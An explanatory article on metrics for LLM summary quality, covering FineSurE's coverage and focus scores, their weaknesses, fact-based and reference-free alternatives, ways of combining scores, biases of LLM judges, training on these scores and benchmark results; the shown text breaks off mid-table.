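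Coverage also depends on how finely the facts are divided. Song and colleagues' prompt for extracting key facts includes nine examples about Kevin Carr, who was running around the world. Three of them are that he set off from Haytor, that he set off from Dartmoor and that he started in July 2013. A summary that leaves out the start of his journey would lose a third of its coverage, though most people would probably call that one omission.

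A factual error can lower several scores at once. If Summary 1 put the budget cut at 50%, that sentence would be unfaithful and would no longer match the key fact about the budget, so coverage would fall to 2/4 and focus to 2/3. The coverage score alone doesn't show whether the summary left out the budget or got it wrong. *ARC* (2025), a later method for measuring coverage in summaries of long documents, counts missing and incorrect facts separately, which helps when fixing a summarizer because the two faults may need different remedies.

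### How closely FineSurE matched human scores

Song and colleagues tested FineSurE on REALSumm, a collection of 2,500 news article summaries written by 25 systems. The collection includes key facts and human judgments of which facts each summary contains. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo for the alignment and measured how well FineSurE's scores for individual summaries correlated with scores calculated from the human judgments.

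They compared it with G-Eval, in which GPT-4 rates a whole summary on a numerical scale. G-Eval doesn't rate coverage or focus by default, so they first used its coherence and relevance ratings as the nearest equivalents. They then rewrote its instructions so that GPT-4 rated coverage and focus directly, and finally gave it the key facts as well.

| Method | Coverage | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.484 | 0.387 |
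| G-Eval | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| G-Eval with rewritten instructions | 0.301 | 0.284 |
| G-Eval with human-written key facts | 0.546 | 0.453 |
| FineSurE with machine-made key facts | 0.571 | 0.438 |
| FineSurE with human-written key facts | 0.688 | 0.505 |

Most of FineSurE's lead over G-Eval comes from having a list of key facts. Asking G-Eval about the right dimension did not improve its results, but giving it the key facts closed about 60% of the gap on coverage and 70% on focus. Checking the facts one at a time accounts for the rest. In one example, people found eight of ten key facts in a summary and FineSurE found seven, but G-Eval rated the summary's coverage 2 out of 5.

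The fall from 0.688 to 0.571 with machine-made key facts is more serious than it may appear, because GPT-4 extracted those facts from the same human reference summary that people used for their lists. A person had already decided what mattered, so the loss comes from differences in how people and GPT-4 divided the same short text into facts. A model that had to choose key facts from the source article would probably do worse, because models and people agree poorly about what is important.

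The human scores also use FineSurE's own formulas and, in the best case, its own list of facts. A correlation of 0.688 is good evidence that GPT-4 can match facts to sentences roughly as people do. On individual key facts, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The correlation isn't evidence that readers would prefer higher-scoring summaries.

Scores for individual summaries are noisy, but much of the noise averages out in comparisons between systems. FineSurE's ranking of the 25 systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.949 for coverage and 0.880 for focus. G-Eval did almost as well on coverage, at 0.908, but reached only 0.582 on focus. The scores are therefore more reliable for choosing between summarizers than for flagging individual bad summaries.

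These results are from 2024 and cover short news articles, and GPT-4 Turbo is far behind today's models. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) and the benchmark OmniCSEval still use the same formulas. Later work has mainly changed the texts, the counting method and the treatment of minor facts.

Lee and colleagues extended the test to nine types of text, including meetings, medical papers and science fiction, some of them more than 10,000 words long. They had human annotators match key facts to the sentences of 2,025 summaries. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which has the same scale as kappa), was 0.80 for how-to articles but only 0.41 for medical papers.

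Lee and colleagues then compared several automatic methods with the human scores. Across nine types of text, a version of G-Eval with instructions written for each dimension had correlations of 0.32 to 0.68 for coverage and 0.02 to 0.49 for focus. The correlation was lower for focus on every type. Every judge model that Song and colleagues tried also did worse on focus than on coverage. An automatic focus score is therefore weak evidence of how focused a single summary is, at least with judges from 2024.

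### Long sentences and repeated facts

A better judge wouldn't fix FineSurE's focus score, because part of the problem is in the formula. It counts sentences, and a writer can put any number of facts into a sentence. Here is Summary 2 again, with its three minor facts packed into the sentences that contain key facts:

"The meeting started ten minutes late, and attendees heard that the budget falls by 15%. People liked the new logo, and the launch moves to June. The launch goes ahead only if a safety test passes. Priya runs the test, and the next meeting is in Room 4."

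Every sentence now matches a key fact, so focus rises from 4/7 to 4/4. But the summary still has all seven facts and is no quicker to read. Someone could join the entire meeting record into one sentence and get a perfect score for both coverage and focus.

Combining key facts into one sentence can instead lower the focus score. Suppose one sentence is "The budget falls by 15%, and the launch moves to June if a safety test run by Priya passes", and three short sentences contain the minor facts. Only one of the four sentences matches a key fact, so focus is 25%. All three versions have the same content, but focus is 57%, 100% or 25% depending on how the facts are divided into sentences.

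Repeating a key fact doesn't lower focus either. If Summary 1 stated the budget cut twice, its focus would be 4/4 instead of 3/3. Repeating the budget sentence in Summary 2 would raise its focus from 4/7 to 5/8, because the extra sentence also matches a key fact. ROUGE precision would fall in such a case, since a repeated word counts as shared only as many times as it appears in the reference.

This is partly a matter of definition, since Koto and colleagues' definition of focus also ignores repetition. They leave redundancy to future work, noting that it will matter more as summaries get longer. But readers may assume that the score covers repetition. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* describes FineSurE's measure as capturing how much of a summary is meaningful "rather than redundant or off-topic", although the formula detects only off-topic sentences.

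The tests against human scores couldn't have exposed either flaw. REALSumm had no human labels for focus, so Song and colleagues asked three annotators to mark whether each sentence conveyed at least one key fact. A packed sentence counts the same under those labels as it does in FineSurE. Lee and colleagues' human scores also count sentences. It's unclear how much this distorts comparisons between real systems, but a model that usually writes long sentences will have an advantage over one that writes short ones.

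### Counting facts instead of sentences

The obvious repair is to divide the summary into atomic facts, each a single piece of information, and to count those:

$$\text{focus} = \frac{\text{important facts in the summary}}{\text{all facts in the summary}}$$

*Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025) takes this approach in its instructions to human annotators. They list the atomic facts in a summary of a story, then check whether each appears in one of the reference summaries. This is how the two ways of counting compare on the meeting example:

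| Version | Coverage | Focus by sentence | Focus by fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 3/4 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Summary 2 | 4/4 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| Summary 2, minor facts packed in | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/7 |
| Summary 2, key facts in one sentence | 4/4 | 1/4 | 4/7 |
| Summary 2, budget sentence repeated | 4/4 | 5/8 | 5/8, or 4/7 if duplicates count once |

Counting facts makes punctuation irrelevant but still doesn't penalize repetition. Even if duplicates count only once, the score returns to 4/7, as if the repeated sentence weren't there. Penalizing a repeated fact would require counting its second occurrence as unimportant, which would give 4/8 here.

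The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one fact. "Priya runs the safety test" could be one fact or two: that Priya runs the test and that the test concerns safety. If it is counted as two and only the first is on the list of key facts, Summary 1's focus drops from 3/3 to 3/4. Models can divide text into facts badly. When Lee and colleagues tried a method that checks faithfulness fact by fact, its scores had almost no correlation with human scores on any of the nine types of text. They blame the step that generates the facts, which often produced overlapping or incorrect ones. They tested faithfulness rather than focus, and used GPT-4 Turbo, but a focus score that relied on the same step would have the same weakness.

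Coverage and focus should also be measured against the same standard. In the study of narrative texts, annotators measure coverage against a list of key facts they write after reading the story, but they measure focus against the reference summaries. A summary containing only key facts could still lose points on focus if the reference summaries omit some of those facts.

Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, build on FineSurE and penalize minor facts one by one. A language model extracts between 20 and 100 facts from the source and labels each as a main point or a supporting detail. The summary's score is:

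$$\frac{\text{main points in summary}}{\text{main points in source}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{supporting details in summary}}{\text{supporting details in source}}\right)$$

The meeting record has four main points and six supporting details. Summary 1 scores 3/4 × (1 − 0/6), or 0.75. Summary 2 scores 4/4 × (1 − 3/6), or 0.5, and packing its minor facts into other sentences makes no difference. (The formula merges coverage and focus into one number, and here it ranks the summary without the safety condition first.)

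The penalty depends on the source as well as the summary. If the record had 60 minor facts instead of six, Summary 2 would score 0.95, though three of its seven facts would still be padding. For a long source, the penalty will therefore be tiny even when readers would notice the over-inclusion. Focus doesn't have this problem, because its denominator is the content of the summary.

Fahimi and colleagues developed the score because a language model's overall ratings no longer distinguished between systems. On summaries of 445 contracts, eight models' average completeness ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, and their average understandability ratings differed by only 0.025. The new score ranged from 0.16 to 0.50. A wider range makes models easier to rank, but the ranking could still be wrong. Fahimi and colleagues say they have not yet compared their scores with people's preferences. On a second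 collection of summaries, which describe screenshots from bug reports, the human-written summaries scored lower than those of seven of the eight models.

Their results also show how much a coverage score depends on its denominator. The contract summaries contained between 6% and 20% of *all* extracted facts, which is not necessarily poor coverage, because most of those facts are supporting details that a summary should leave out. A "fact coverage" percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is a share of the key facts or of everything in the source.

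Scores also depend on how strict the matching is. Alongside facts, Fahimi and colleagues extract the main and secondary questions that each source answers, and score summaries on those with the same formula. Every model scored higher on questions than on facts. One model's contract summaries, for example, scored 0.75 on questions and 0.50 on facts. They attribute much of this difference to the matching rules, which give a summary credit for a question if it contains enough information to answer it, but for a fact only if it conveys that fact.

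### Measuring wordiness without a reference

All of these methods need a reference summary or a list of facts. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, propose a measure that needs neither. It counts a text as wordy if a model can make it much shorter without changing its meaning. They designed it for chatbots' answers to questions, but the idea applies equally to summaries.

A language model produces three shorter versions of an answer. One is a summary in new words, one consists of the most relevant sentences, and one is the original text with every non-essential word removed. A further prompt checks whether each version keeps the meaning and all the names, dates and places. If |*A*| is the number of words in the answer, and |*AS*|, |*ES*| and |*RW*| are the lengths of the three versions, the formula simplifies to:

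$$\text{ConCISE} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{|AS|}{|A|} + \frac{|ES|}{|A|} + \frac{|RW|}{|A|}\right)$$

Ghafari and colleagues describe |*AS*| and the other terms as differences in length, but the formula makes sense only if these terms are the lengths of the shortened versions. A 100-word answer with shortened versions of 60, 70 and 80 words scores 0.7, and an answer that no one can shorten scores 1.

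To test the measure, they took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write a padded version of each, with repetition and filler but no new facts. Three people then rated how concise the answers were and compared them in pairs. The measure's scores had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.628 when GPT-4o was the judge, and between 0.473 and 0.537 with three other models. In the paired comparisons, the measure matched people's choices 90% to 94% of the time. When a model chose the more concise answer directly, its choice matched theirs only 39% of the time, worse than guessing.

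The padded answers were longer by design, which makes the 94% figure less impressive. Always picking the shorter answer might have done just as well, but Ghafari and colleagues don't report that comparison. A harder test would use answers of similar length, some full of information and others full of filler.

This kind of score could detect the repetition that FineSurE misses. A model shortening Summary 1 would presumably delete the repeated budget sentence, and the score would fall. But a summary can be concise and still lack focus. "People liked the new logo" can hardly be shortened, so a summary made up entirely of such remarks could score close to 1. The model is given neither the source nor a list of key facts, so it cannot identify the logo as unimportant.

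Using the model to identify what is essential can also cause the opposite error. Ghafari and colleagues warn that a legally required disclosure in a financial answer may look redundant. In the meeting example, a model told to cut as much as possible might shorten "The launch moves to June. The launch goes ahead only if a safety test passes" to "Launch: June". If the check on meaning missed this, Summary 2 would get a lower score for including the condition that the events manager needs.

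## The trade-off between coverage and focus

It is easy to get a perfect score on either measure alone. A copy of the whole meeting record has a coverage of 4/4 but a focus of 4/10. The single sentence "The budget falls by 15%" has a focus of 1/1 but a coverage of 1/4. Useful summaries fall between these extremes, where improving one score often lowers the other.

### What a length limit does

*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* attributes the trade-off to the limited number of words available for a summary, which forces a choice about what to include. That is broadly right, but a limit doesn't set the two scores against each other by itself. Suppose a source has *K* key facts, and a summary has *n* facts, *h* of them key. Coverage is *h*/*K* and focus is *h*/*n*, so:

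$$\frac{\text{coverage}}{\text{focus}} = \frac{n}{K}$$

At a fixed length, the ratio of coverage to focus is fixed, so the two scores rise and fall together. Replacing a minor fact with a key one raises both. The length also limits how high the scores can go. If the record has four key facts, a summary of three facts can't have a coverage above 3/4, and a summary of seven can't have a focus above 4/7. Only a summary of exactly four facts can score perfectly on both.

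A writer who knew which facts were key would simply stop at four. The conflict arises because the writer has to guess. Suppose a model ranks the facts in the meeting record by how important they seem, and puts the room number above the condition on the launch. As its summary gets longer, the scores change like this:

| Facts in summary | Latest addition | Coverage | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The budget falls by 15% | 1/4 | 1/1 |
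| 2 | The launch moves to June | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| 3 | Priya runs the test | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| 4 | The next meeting is in Room 4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | The launch goes ahead only if a safety test passes | 4/4 | 4/5 |
| 7 | The late start and the logo | 4/4 | 4/7 |
| 10 | Everything else | 4/4 | 4/10 |

The third row has the same facts as Summary 1, and the row with seven facts matches Summary 2. To include the condition, this model must also include the room number, so coverage rises from 3/4 to 4/4 while focus falls from 3/3 to 4/5. If the model had ranked the condition above the room number, it could have stopped at four facts with perfect scores on both measures. A summarizer that gets better at choosing facts can therefore raise both scores, but the two conflict when it keeps the same ranking and only changes the length.

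Asking a model to be brief usually improves focus and reduces coverage. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) uses a version of ROUGE to compare ten models' ordinary answers to questions with their answers when told to be brief. For six of the ten, precision rose and recall fell. Gemma 2 9B's precision, for example, rose from 21.3 to 41.5, while its recall fell from 57.0 to 46.0. One small model, Phi-3-mini, improved slightly on both. ROUGE only counts shared words, and the paper tested answers to questions, but the pattern is probably similar for summaries.

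Evidence from summaries themselves is less clear than it looks. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* examines 13,348 summaries with FineSurE scores. The average correlation between coverage and focus was −0.04 among summaries that scored above 0.5 on either measure, and −0.85 among those that scored above 0.9 on either. The paper presents the second result as a strong trade-off.

Much of that drop is probably an artifact of how the summaries were selected. Every summary in the second group has at least one score close to 1, and the researchers had already removed those that were perfect on both measures. Among the rest, a summary with a very high score on one measure almost always has a lower score on the other, even if the two measures are unrelated. The near-zero correlation in the larger group suggests that, across different summarizers, how well they choose what to include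 matters about as much as length.

### Combining two scores into one

People who compare summarizers often want a single number. The usual choice is the F-measure, which *Reformulating van Rijsbergen's $F_{\beta}$ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) traces to a 1979 book on search by the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{focus} \times \text{coverage}}{\beta^2 \times \text{focus} + \text{coverage}}$$

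The weight β is meant to be how many times more important coverage is than focus. With β = 1, the formula gives the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two. F2 favors coverage, and F0.5 favors focus. This is how the meeting summaries compare, along with the two extreme cases:

| Summary | Coverage | Focus | F1 | F2 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.789 | 1.750 | 0.750 |
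| Summary 2 | 1.000 | 0.571 | 0.727 | 0.870 | 1.571 | 0.571 |
| Copy of the record | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.571 | 0.769 | 1.400 | 0.400 |
| One key sentence | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.294 | 1.250 | 0.250 |

Summary 1 scores higher than Summary 2 on F1 but lower on F2, only because the two measures weight coverage and focus differently. The summaries tie at β = 1.5, where both score 0.8125.

The effect of β is easier to see when the formula uses counts. If a summary has *h* key facts, *o* omissions and *v* over-inclusions, then:

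$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,h}{(1+\beta^2)\,h + \beta^2 o + v}$$

In the denominator, one omission counts as much as β² over-inclusions. Under F2, leaving out the safety condition therefore counts as much as adding four remarks about logos and rooms. Once β passes about 2.1, a copy of the entire record outscores Summary 1, so anyone who uses a score that favors coverage this heavily needs a separate limit on length.

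Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) show in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* that F1 often isn't neutral between the two. They look for the β for which Fβ gives a ranking halfway between those by precision and by recall, measuring distance as the number of swaps between neighbors needed to turn one ranking into another. For 16 entries in a medical imaging competition, changing β produced 44 different rankings. The halfway point was at β = 0.426, and for any β of 1.508 or more the ranking was the same as by recall alone.

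Piérard and colleagues studied classifiers rather than summaries, but the arithmetic is the same. Their halfway point is a compromise between two lists, and readers may not want a compromise. An events manager who could lose a deposit should probably use a β well above 1, wherever the halfway point is.

The other ways of combining the scores discard different information. A coverage of 0.9 and a focus of 0.1 have the same sum as two scores of 0.5, though few readers would consider those summaries equally good. The harmonic mean separates them, at 0.18 and 0.50, but it is the same whether coverage or focus is the low score. In one set of results from *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, a model that averaged 0.46 on coverage and 0.99 on focus had the same average harmonic mean, 0.60, as a model that averaged 0.64 on both.

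The minimum depends only on the lower score. If Summary 1 also included the room number, its focus would drop from 1 to 0.75, but its minimum would stay at 0.75. Since every combined score loses information, it is better to report coverage and focus separately, and to add a combined score only with a stated reason for its weighting.

### How people weigh the two errors

The best reason for a weight would be evidence of how much each error bothers readers. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, collected such evidence for their InstruSum benchmark. They chose BBC news articles of about 1,000 to 1,200 words and wrote specific requests, such as one for a bullet-point summary of a gold mine's history. For each of 100 requests, people ranked five summaries, four by language models and one by a person who had edited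 a model's draft.

Three annotators ranked each set of summaries several times: by overall quality, by whether they lacked crucial information, and by whether they contained information irrelevant to the request. Agreement with the overall ranking was 0.611 for missing information but only 0.412 for irrelevant information. The two specific rankings agreed with each other at 0.209, so annotators were distinguishing between the two problems.

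Liu and colleagues conclude that people favor comprehensive summaries over concise ones. Consistent with this, the edited summaries ranked best at avoiding irrelevant information, but GPT-4's summaries ranked slightly higher overall. The agreement figures can't be converted into a value for β, because they depend on how much the five summaries differed in each respect and because the same people gave both the overall and the specific rankings. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

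Noise may also explain part of the gap. When Liu and colleagues converted the rankings into comparisons between pairs of summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators was 0.37 for missing information and 0.26 for irrelevant information. A noisier ranking will agree less with any other ranking. The difference in noise looks too small to explain the whole gap, so omissions probably mattered more to these annotators.

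Agreement on irrelevance was low even though the conditions were favorable. Each summary had a stated purpose, only about 5% of the workers who took the qualification tests did well enough to take part, and a single task took around half an hour. Omissions were possibly easier to agree on because a missing fact often becomes obvious when another summary contains it. Over-inclusion offers no similar clue, so annotators have to decide for themselves how much background is too much.

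### Length and overlap in judges' preferences

Language models now make many of these comparisons, and their verdicts can implicitly favor coverage. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4's overall verdicts with a rule that always picks the longer summary. GPT-4 agreed with the rule (0.304) more than it agreed with people (0.277). People agreed with the rule much less (0.112).

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) finds that more recent judges strongly prefer longer summaries. In the study, four models summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and four judges then chose between pairs of summaries. When a judge picked a winner, it was the longer summary about 74% of the time, even though the winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average.

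Some of that preference may be justified, since a longer summary can contain more key facts. To remove length as a factor, Zarei and colleagues set a target of 10% of the article's length. Asking for a word count was not enough, because between 7% and 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within a tenth of the target. The researchers therefore used a program that counted the words and returned the draft with the size of the error until the length was right.

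With lengths equalized, the longer summary won only 57% of the time, and the average difference in length was about one word. But many verdicts then depended on position rather than content. When judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed the verdict for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, judges tended to pick the summary next to the article.

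Zarei and colleagues reduced this inconsistency by letting the judges call a pair equal and making them write an analysis of each summary first. Together, the two changes cut disagreement between orders by 44% to 65% when the judges rated each quality separately. The judges then called 51% to 67% of pairs equal in both orders, and consistently preferred one summary in only 9% to 29%. Disagreement remained highest for informativeness, with a median of 42.7%, compared with 4.0% for fluency. Informativeness is the quality closest to coverage, because comparing it means working out which important facts each summary contains.

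No person rated the summaries, so these tests measure only how consistent the judges are and can't show whether they are right. Many of the pairs may have been about equally good. But if one summary in a pair is better, a judge that reverses its choice when the order changes must be wrong at least once.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers, and found almost no correlation between length and verdict. The highest correlation was about 0.01, compared with about 0.25 for Zarei and colleagues' uncontrolled summaries. Newer judges can't fully explain the difference, because both studies included GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS-120b. The type of text, or some difference in the set-up, must matter. A judge that passes a length test on chatbot answers could therefore still favor long summaries.

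Preferring a longer text is also reasonable when the extra length adds content, but not when it is filler. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests these cases separately by either padding an answer with filler or cutting part of a complete answer. All the judges usually preferred the complete answer to the cut one, with accuracies of 88% to 100%. When the answer was padded, three judges, including one from the Llama family, favored the padded version, Claude slightly favored the shorter one, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. In the terms used here, all of these judges rewarded coverage, but only some penalized a loss of focus.

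Wording can influence judges even when summaries are similar in length. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine small models compare human-written summaries of 95 to 105 words with machine-written ones of about 100 words. They measured the word overlap in each pair with ROUGE and BLEU, a similar measure. All but the smallest judge chose the machine-written summary more often when it overlapped less with the human one. When the two were more alike, the judges' choices depended more on the order in which the summaries were shown.

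Fang and colleagues call this a bias toward machine-written text, but they had no human judgments of which summary was better. Human references can be poor summaries, so a machine-written summary that differs a lot from the reference may sometimes be better. The models they used as judges also had at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, the result shows that equal length isn't enough to make a comparison fair.

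### Training on both scores

Training can also change the balance. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on FineSurE scores. They collected summaries by 13 models, had a larger Llama model score them, and built 92,000 pairs of a high-scoring and a lower-scoring summary of the same document. They then trained the small model with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better text in each pair relative to the worse one.

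They also trained versions on one score at a time. FineSurE gave these results:

| Training target | Faithfulness | Coverage | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Faithfulness | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 |
| Coverage | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 |
| Focus | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 |
| Average of all three | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

Training for focus alone almost doubled focus but lowered coverage by 0.090. Training for coverage alone raised coverage by 0.057 and lowered focus by 0.012. Training on the average of the two raised all three scores, presumably because the model got better at choosing facts. Human annotators confirmed the direction of the change on a smaller set of documents, where coverage rose from 0.636 to 0.697 and focus from 0.784 to 0.959.

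Human annotators scored the original model's focus at 0.784, far above the automatic score of 0.450. One likely reason is that the automatic method took its key facts from reference summaries, while the annotators used lists of key facts that people had written for an earlier benchmark. Many sentences counted as over-inclusions in training may therefore have contained facts that the references happened to omit.

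SummLlama, which Song and colleagues trained on the average, has one built-in balance between coverage and focus. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* trains a single model to respond to three requests: favor coverage, favor focus, or balance the two. For each document, training uses 15 candidate summaries, 14 from Song and colleagues' collection and one that the model has just written. It combines three losses, penalties that the model learns to reduce.

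**The ranking loss** makes better summaries more probable. If the candidates are numbered from best to worst, and *s*ₖ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to candidate *k*, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{k}\sum_{j>k}\max\bigl(0,\; s_j - s_k + \lambda(j-k)\bigr)$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better summary is more probable by a large enough margin. Suppose λ = 0.5, the best candidate has a log-probability of −1.0, and the next has −1.2. They are in the right order, but the gap between them is only 0.2, so the pair adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

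The order of the candidates depends on the request. When the request favors coverage, a candidate's score is:

$$\text{coverage} + \text{focus} + \delta\,(\text{coverage} - \text{focus})$$

A request for focus reverses the last term, and a request for balance subtracts δ times the absolute difference. The paper's settings appear to put δ at 0.1, which is enough to break ties. But Summary 1 would still score higher than Summary 2 under a request for coverage, by 1.73 to 1.61. Summary 2 would rank first only if δ were above 0.26.

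The quality loss penalizes the model for giving a high probability to its own new summary when that summary's coverage and focus add up to less than the best candidate's.

**The control loss** uses the ratio *r* of coverage to focus. For a request that favors coverage, it is:

$$L_{\text{control}} = \max\bigl(0,\; (r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{new}}) \times p\bigr)$$

Here *r*_best is the highest ratio among the candidates, and *p* is the new summary's average probability per token. A request for focus rewards a low ratio, and a request for balance rewards one close to 1.

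The control loss mostly teaches the model how long a summary to write, because the ratio of coverage to focus is *n*/*K* when each sentence holds one distinct fact. It can't improve the choice of facts, since a summary that scores 0.1 on both measures is as perfectly balanced as one that scores 0.9 on both. The other two losses have to improve that choice.

The paper reports these FineSurE scores, with coverage first and focus second:

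| Model | Coverage requested | Balance requested | Focus requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompting alone | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.92 |
| SummLlama | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.68 / 0.97 | 0.46 / 0.99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompting alone | 0.88 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.69 / 0.82 |

The middle column is the safest to compare, because for the other two requests the researchers excluded summaries that were perfect on both measures and so left nothing to trade off. Excluding them lowers the averages most for the models with the highest share of perfect summaries. It also explains why the trained Llama seems to cover less when asked for coverage (0.72) than when asked for balance (0.75). Adding the perfect summaries back, using the proportions in the paper, raises the 0.72 to roughly 0.78.

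When the request was for balance, training raised Llama's coverage by 0.05 and its focus by 0.16. It also raised focus in two other small models, by 0.11 in Qwen and 0.10 in Mistral, but lowered their coverage slightly, by 0.01 and 0.02. Mistral's average faithfulness across the three requests fell from 0.90 to 0.81, while Llama's and Qwen's did not change.

Control improved only for focus. The researchers measured each summary's tilt toward the requested quality as the logarithm of the ratio. After training, Llama's average tilt doubled from 0.31 to 0.62 when focus was requested, but fell from 0.38 to 0.15 when coverage was requested. SummLlama was even less responsive, and favored focus even when coverage was requested.

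FineSurE supplied both the training signal and these results, so the models may have learned to score well on its formulas without serving readers better. The researchers therefore rescored the summaries with a version of G-Eval, which rates each quality out of 5. When the request was for balance, Llama's coverage rating rose from 3.06 to 3.19, but its focus rating fell from 3.94 to 3.89. SummLlama's focus rating was 3.82, below the untrained Llama's, despite its near-perfect focus score under FineSurE.

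G-Eval's focus ratings have often matched human judgments poorly, so they don't prove that the trained models' focus gains under FineSurE are illusory. But the models may have made some of those gains just by writing longer sentences. Counting the facts in their summaries would show whether they did.

The paper's human test measured only coverage. Five annotators compared summaries that the trained Llama had written for different requests, and their choice of the more complete one matched the request 85% of the time. The two summaries in each pair had the same number of sentences but not necessarily the same number of words, so annotators may sometimes have chosen the one with longer sentences.

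Prompting a stronger model may work as well as training a small one. GPT-4 Turbo had a higher average harmonic mean than the trained Llama on all three requests. With a single prompt to list the key facts before summarizing, GPT-4o almost equaled the trained Llama, scoring 0.74 for coverage and 0.84 for focus when asked for balance. But GPT-4o was also the judge, and according to the paper, judges tend to favor models similar to themselves.

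## How often language models omit and over-include

For the OmniCSEval benchmark, Zhou and colleagues had 28 models each summarize 1,800 conversations. GPT-5 had the highest coverage, at 81.7%, with a focus of 80.5% and a faithfulness of 96.4%. It still omitted almost a fifth of the key facts, and almost a fifth of its sentences conveyed no key facts. On average, the models had a coverage of 60% and a focus of 79%.

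### Scores by type of conversation

The conversations come from 13 existing collections and range from 128 to 32,000 tokens, with 300 of each of six types. The 28 models produced 50,400 summaries in total. This table compares GPT-5, from August 2025, with a version of GPT-4o from nine months earlier (coverage first, focus second):

| Type of conversation | Average tokens | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
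| Daily life | 215 | 74.1 / 87.7 | 81.8 / 87.8 |
| Customer service | 266 | 80.2 / 82.2 | 91.1 / 83.5 |
| Healthcare | 1,074 | 73.7 / 90.3 | 91.2 / 90.3 |
| Media interviews | 1,683 | 50.4 / 74.0 | 70.1 / 81.3 |
| Meetings | 10,261 | 36.5 / 56.0 | 80.7 / 63.6 |
| Screenplays | 12,868 | 42.5 / 66.4 | 75.1 / 76.7 |

GPT-4o's meeting summaries omitted nearly two thirds of the key facts, and GPT-5's omitted about a fifth. Focus improved much less, and more than a third of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries still matched no key fact. DeepSeek-R1's meeting summaries had the best focus, 74.4%, but their coverage was only 53.9%.

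The newest of the 28 models dates from November 2025. Coverage of meetings more than doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, so these scores are probably a poor guide to how much today's best models omit.

### Who chose the key facts

Gemini 3 Pro listed candidate key facts for each conversation, then reviewed the list and rejected those it classified as non-essential. Zhou and colleagues kept every fact that passed this review. Four of the researchers then checked the 4,759 rejected facts, with moderate to good agreement (a kappa of 0.60), and restored the 1,659 that the reviewers unanimously considered key. The final lists contain 27,631 facts, an average of 15.4 per conversation.

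People therefore chose 6% of the key facts. The other 94% were included because Gemini listed them twice, and no person checked whether they were important.

For example, one of the published lists covers a meeting about a new remote control. Its 19 key facts include the target price of 25 euros, the production cost of 12.50, and the animals that four members of the team drew (a dolphin, an elephant, a tiger and an ant). Most readers probably wouldn't want to read about the drawings, but a summary that left them out would lose 21 points of coverage, and a sentence about the tiger would count toward focus.

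Matching facts to summaries is more reliable. DeepSeek-V3.2's matching decisions agreed closely with human labels on a test set of 120 summaries (an F1 of 0.958, averaged over matches and non-matches). Two other judge models ranked the 28 systems in nearly the same order. But all three judges used the same lists of facts, so their agreement can't show that the lists contain the right ones.

### Reasoning models choose better

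Half of the models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Averaging the scores within each group gives:

| Group | Coverage | Focus | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reasoning models | 70.6 | 83.5 | 95.3 |
| Small reasoning models | 60.8 | 81.5 | 93.9 |
| Large models without reasoning | 58.8 | 77.3 | 95.5 |
| Small models without reasoning | 51.4 | 74.7 | 94.6 |

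Reasoning raises both coverage and focus, which suggests that reasoning models choose facts better and don't just write more. Reasoning does not improve faithfulness and may slightly reduce it.

Zhou and colleagues' main example compares DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size but answers directly. R1 scored higher on coverage (71.7 vs. 60.1) and focus (83.4 vs. 75.8), and slightly lower on faithfulness (95.7 vs. 96.2). Their results table lists R1's faithfulness as 95.3, but its scores on the six types of conversation average 95.7, so the 95.3 is probably an error.

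R1 and V3 differ in more than reasoning, because DeepSeek trained them differently. A cleaner test is to take one model and switch its reasoning on and off, which is possible for three of the systems:

| Model | Change in coverage | Change in focus | Change in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | +4.4 | +4.4 | 0.0 |
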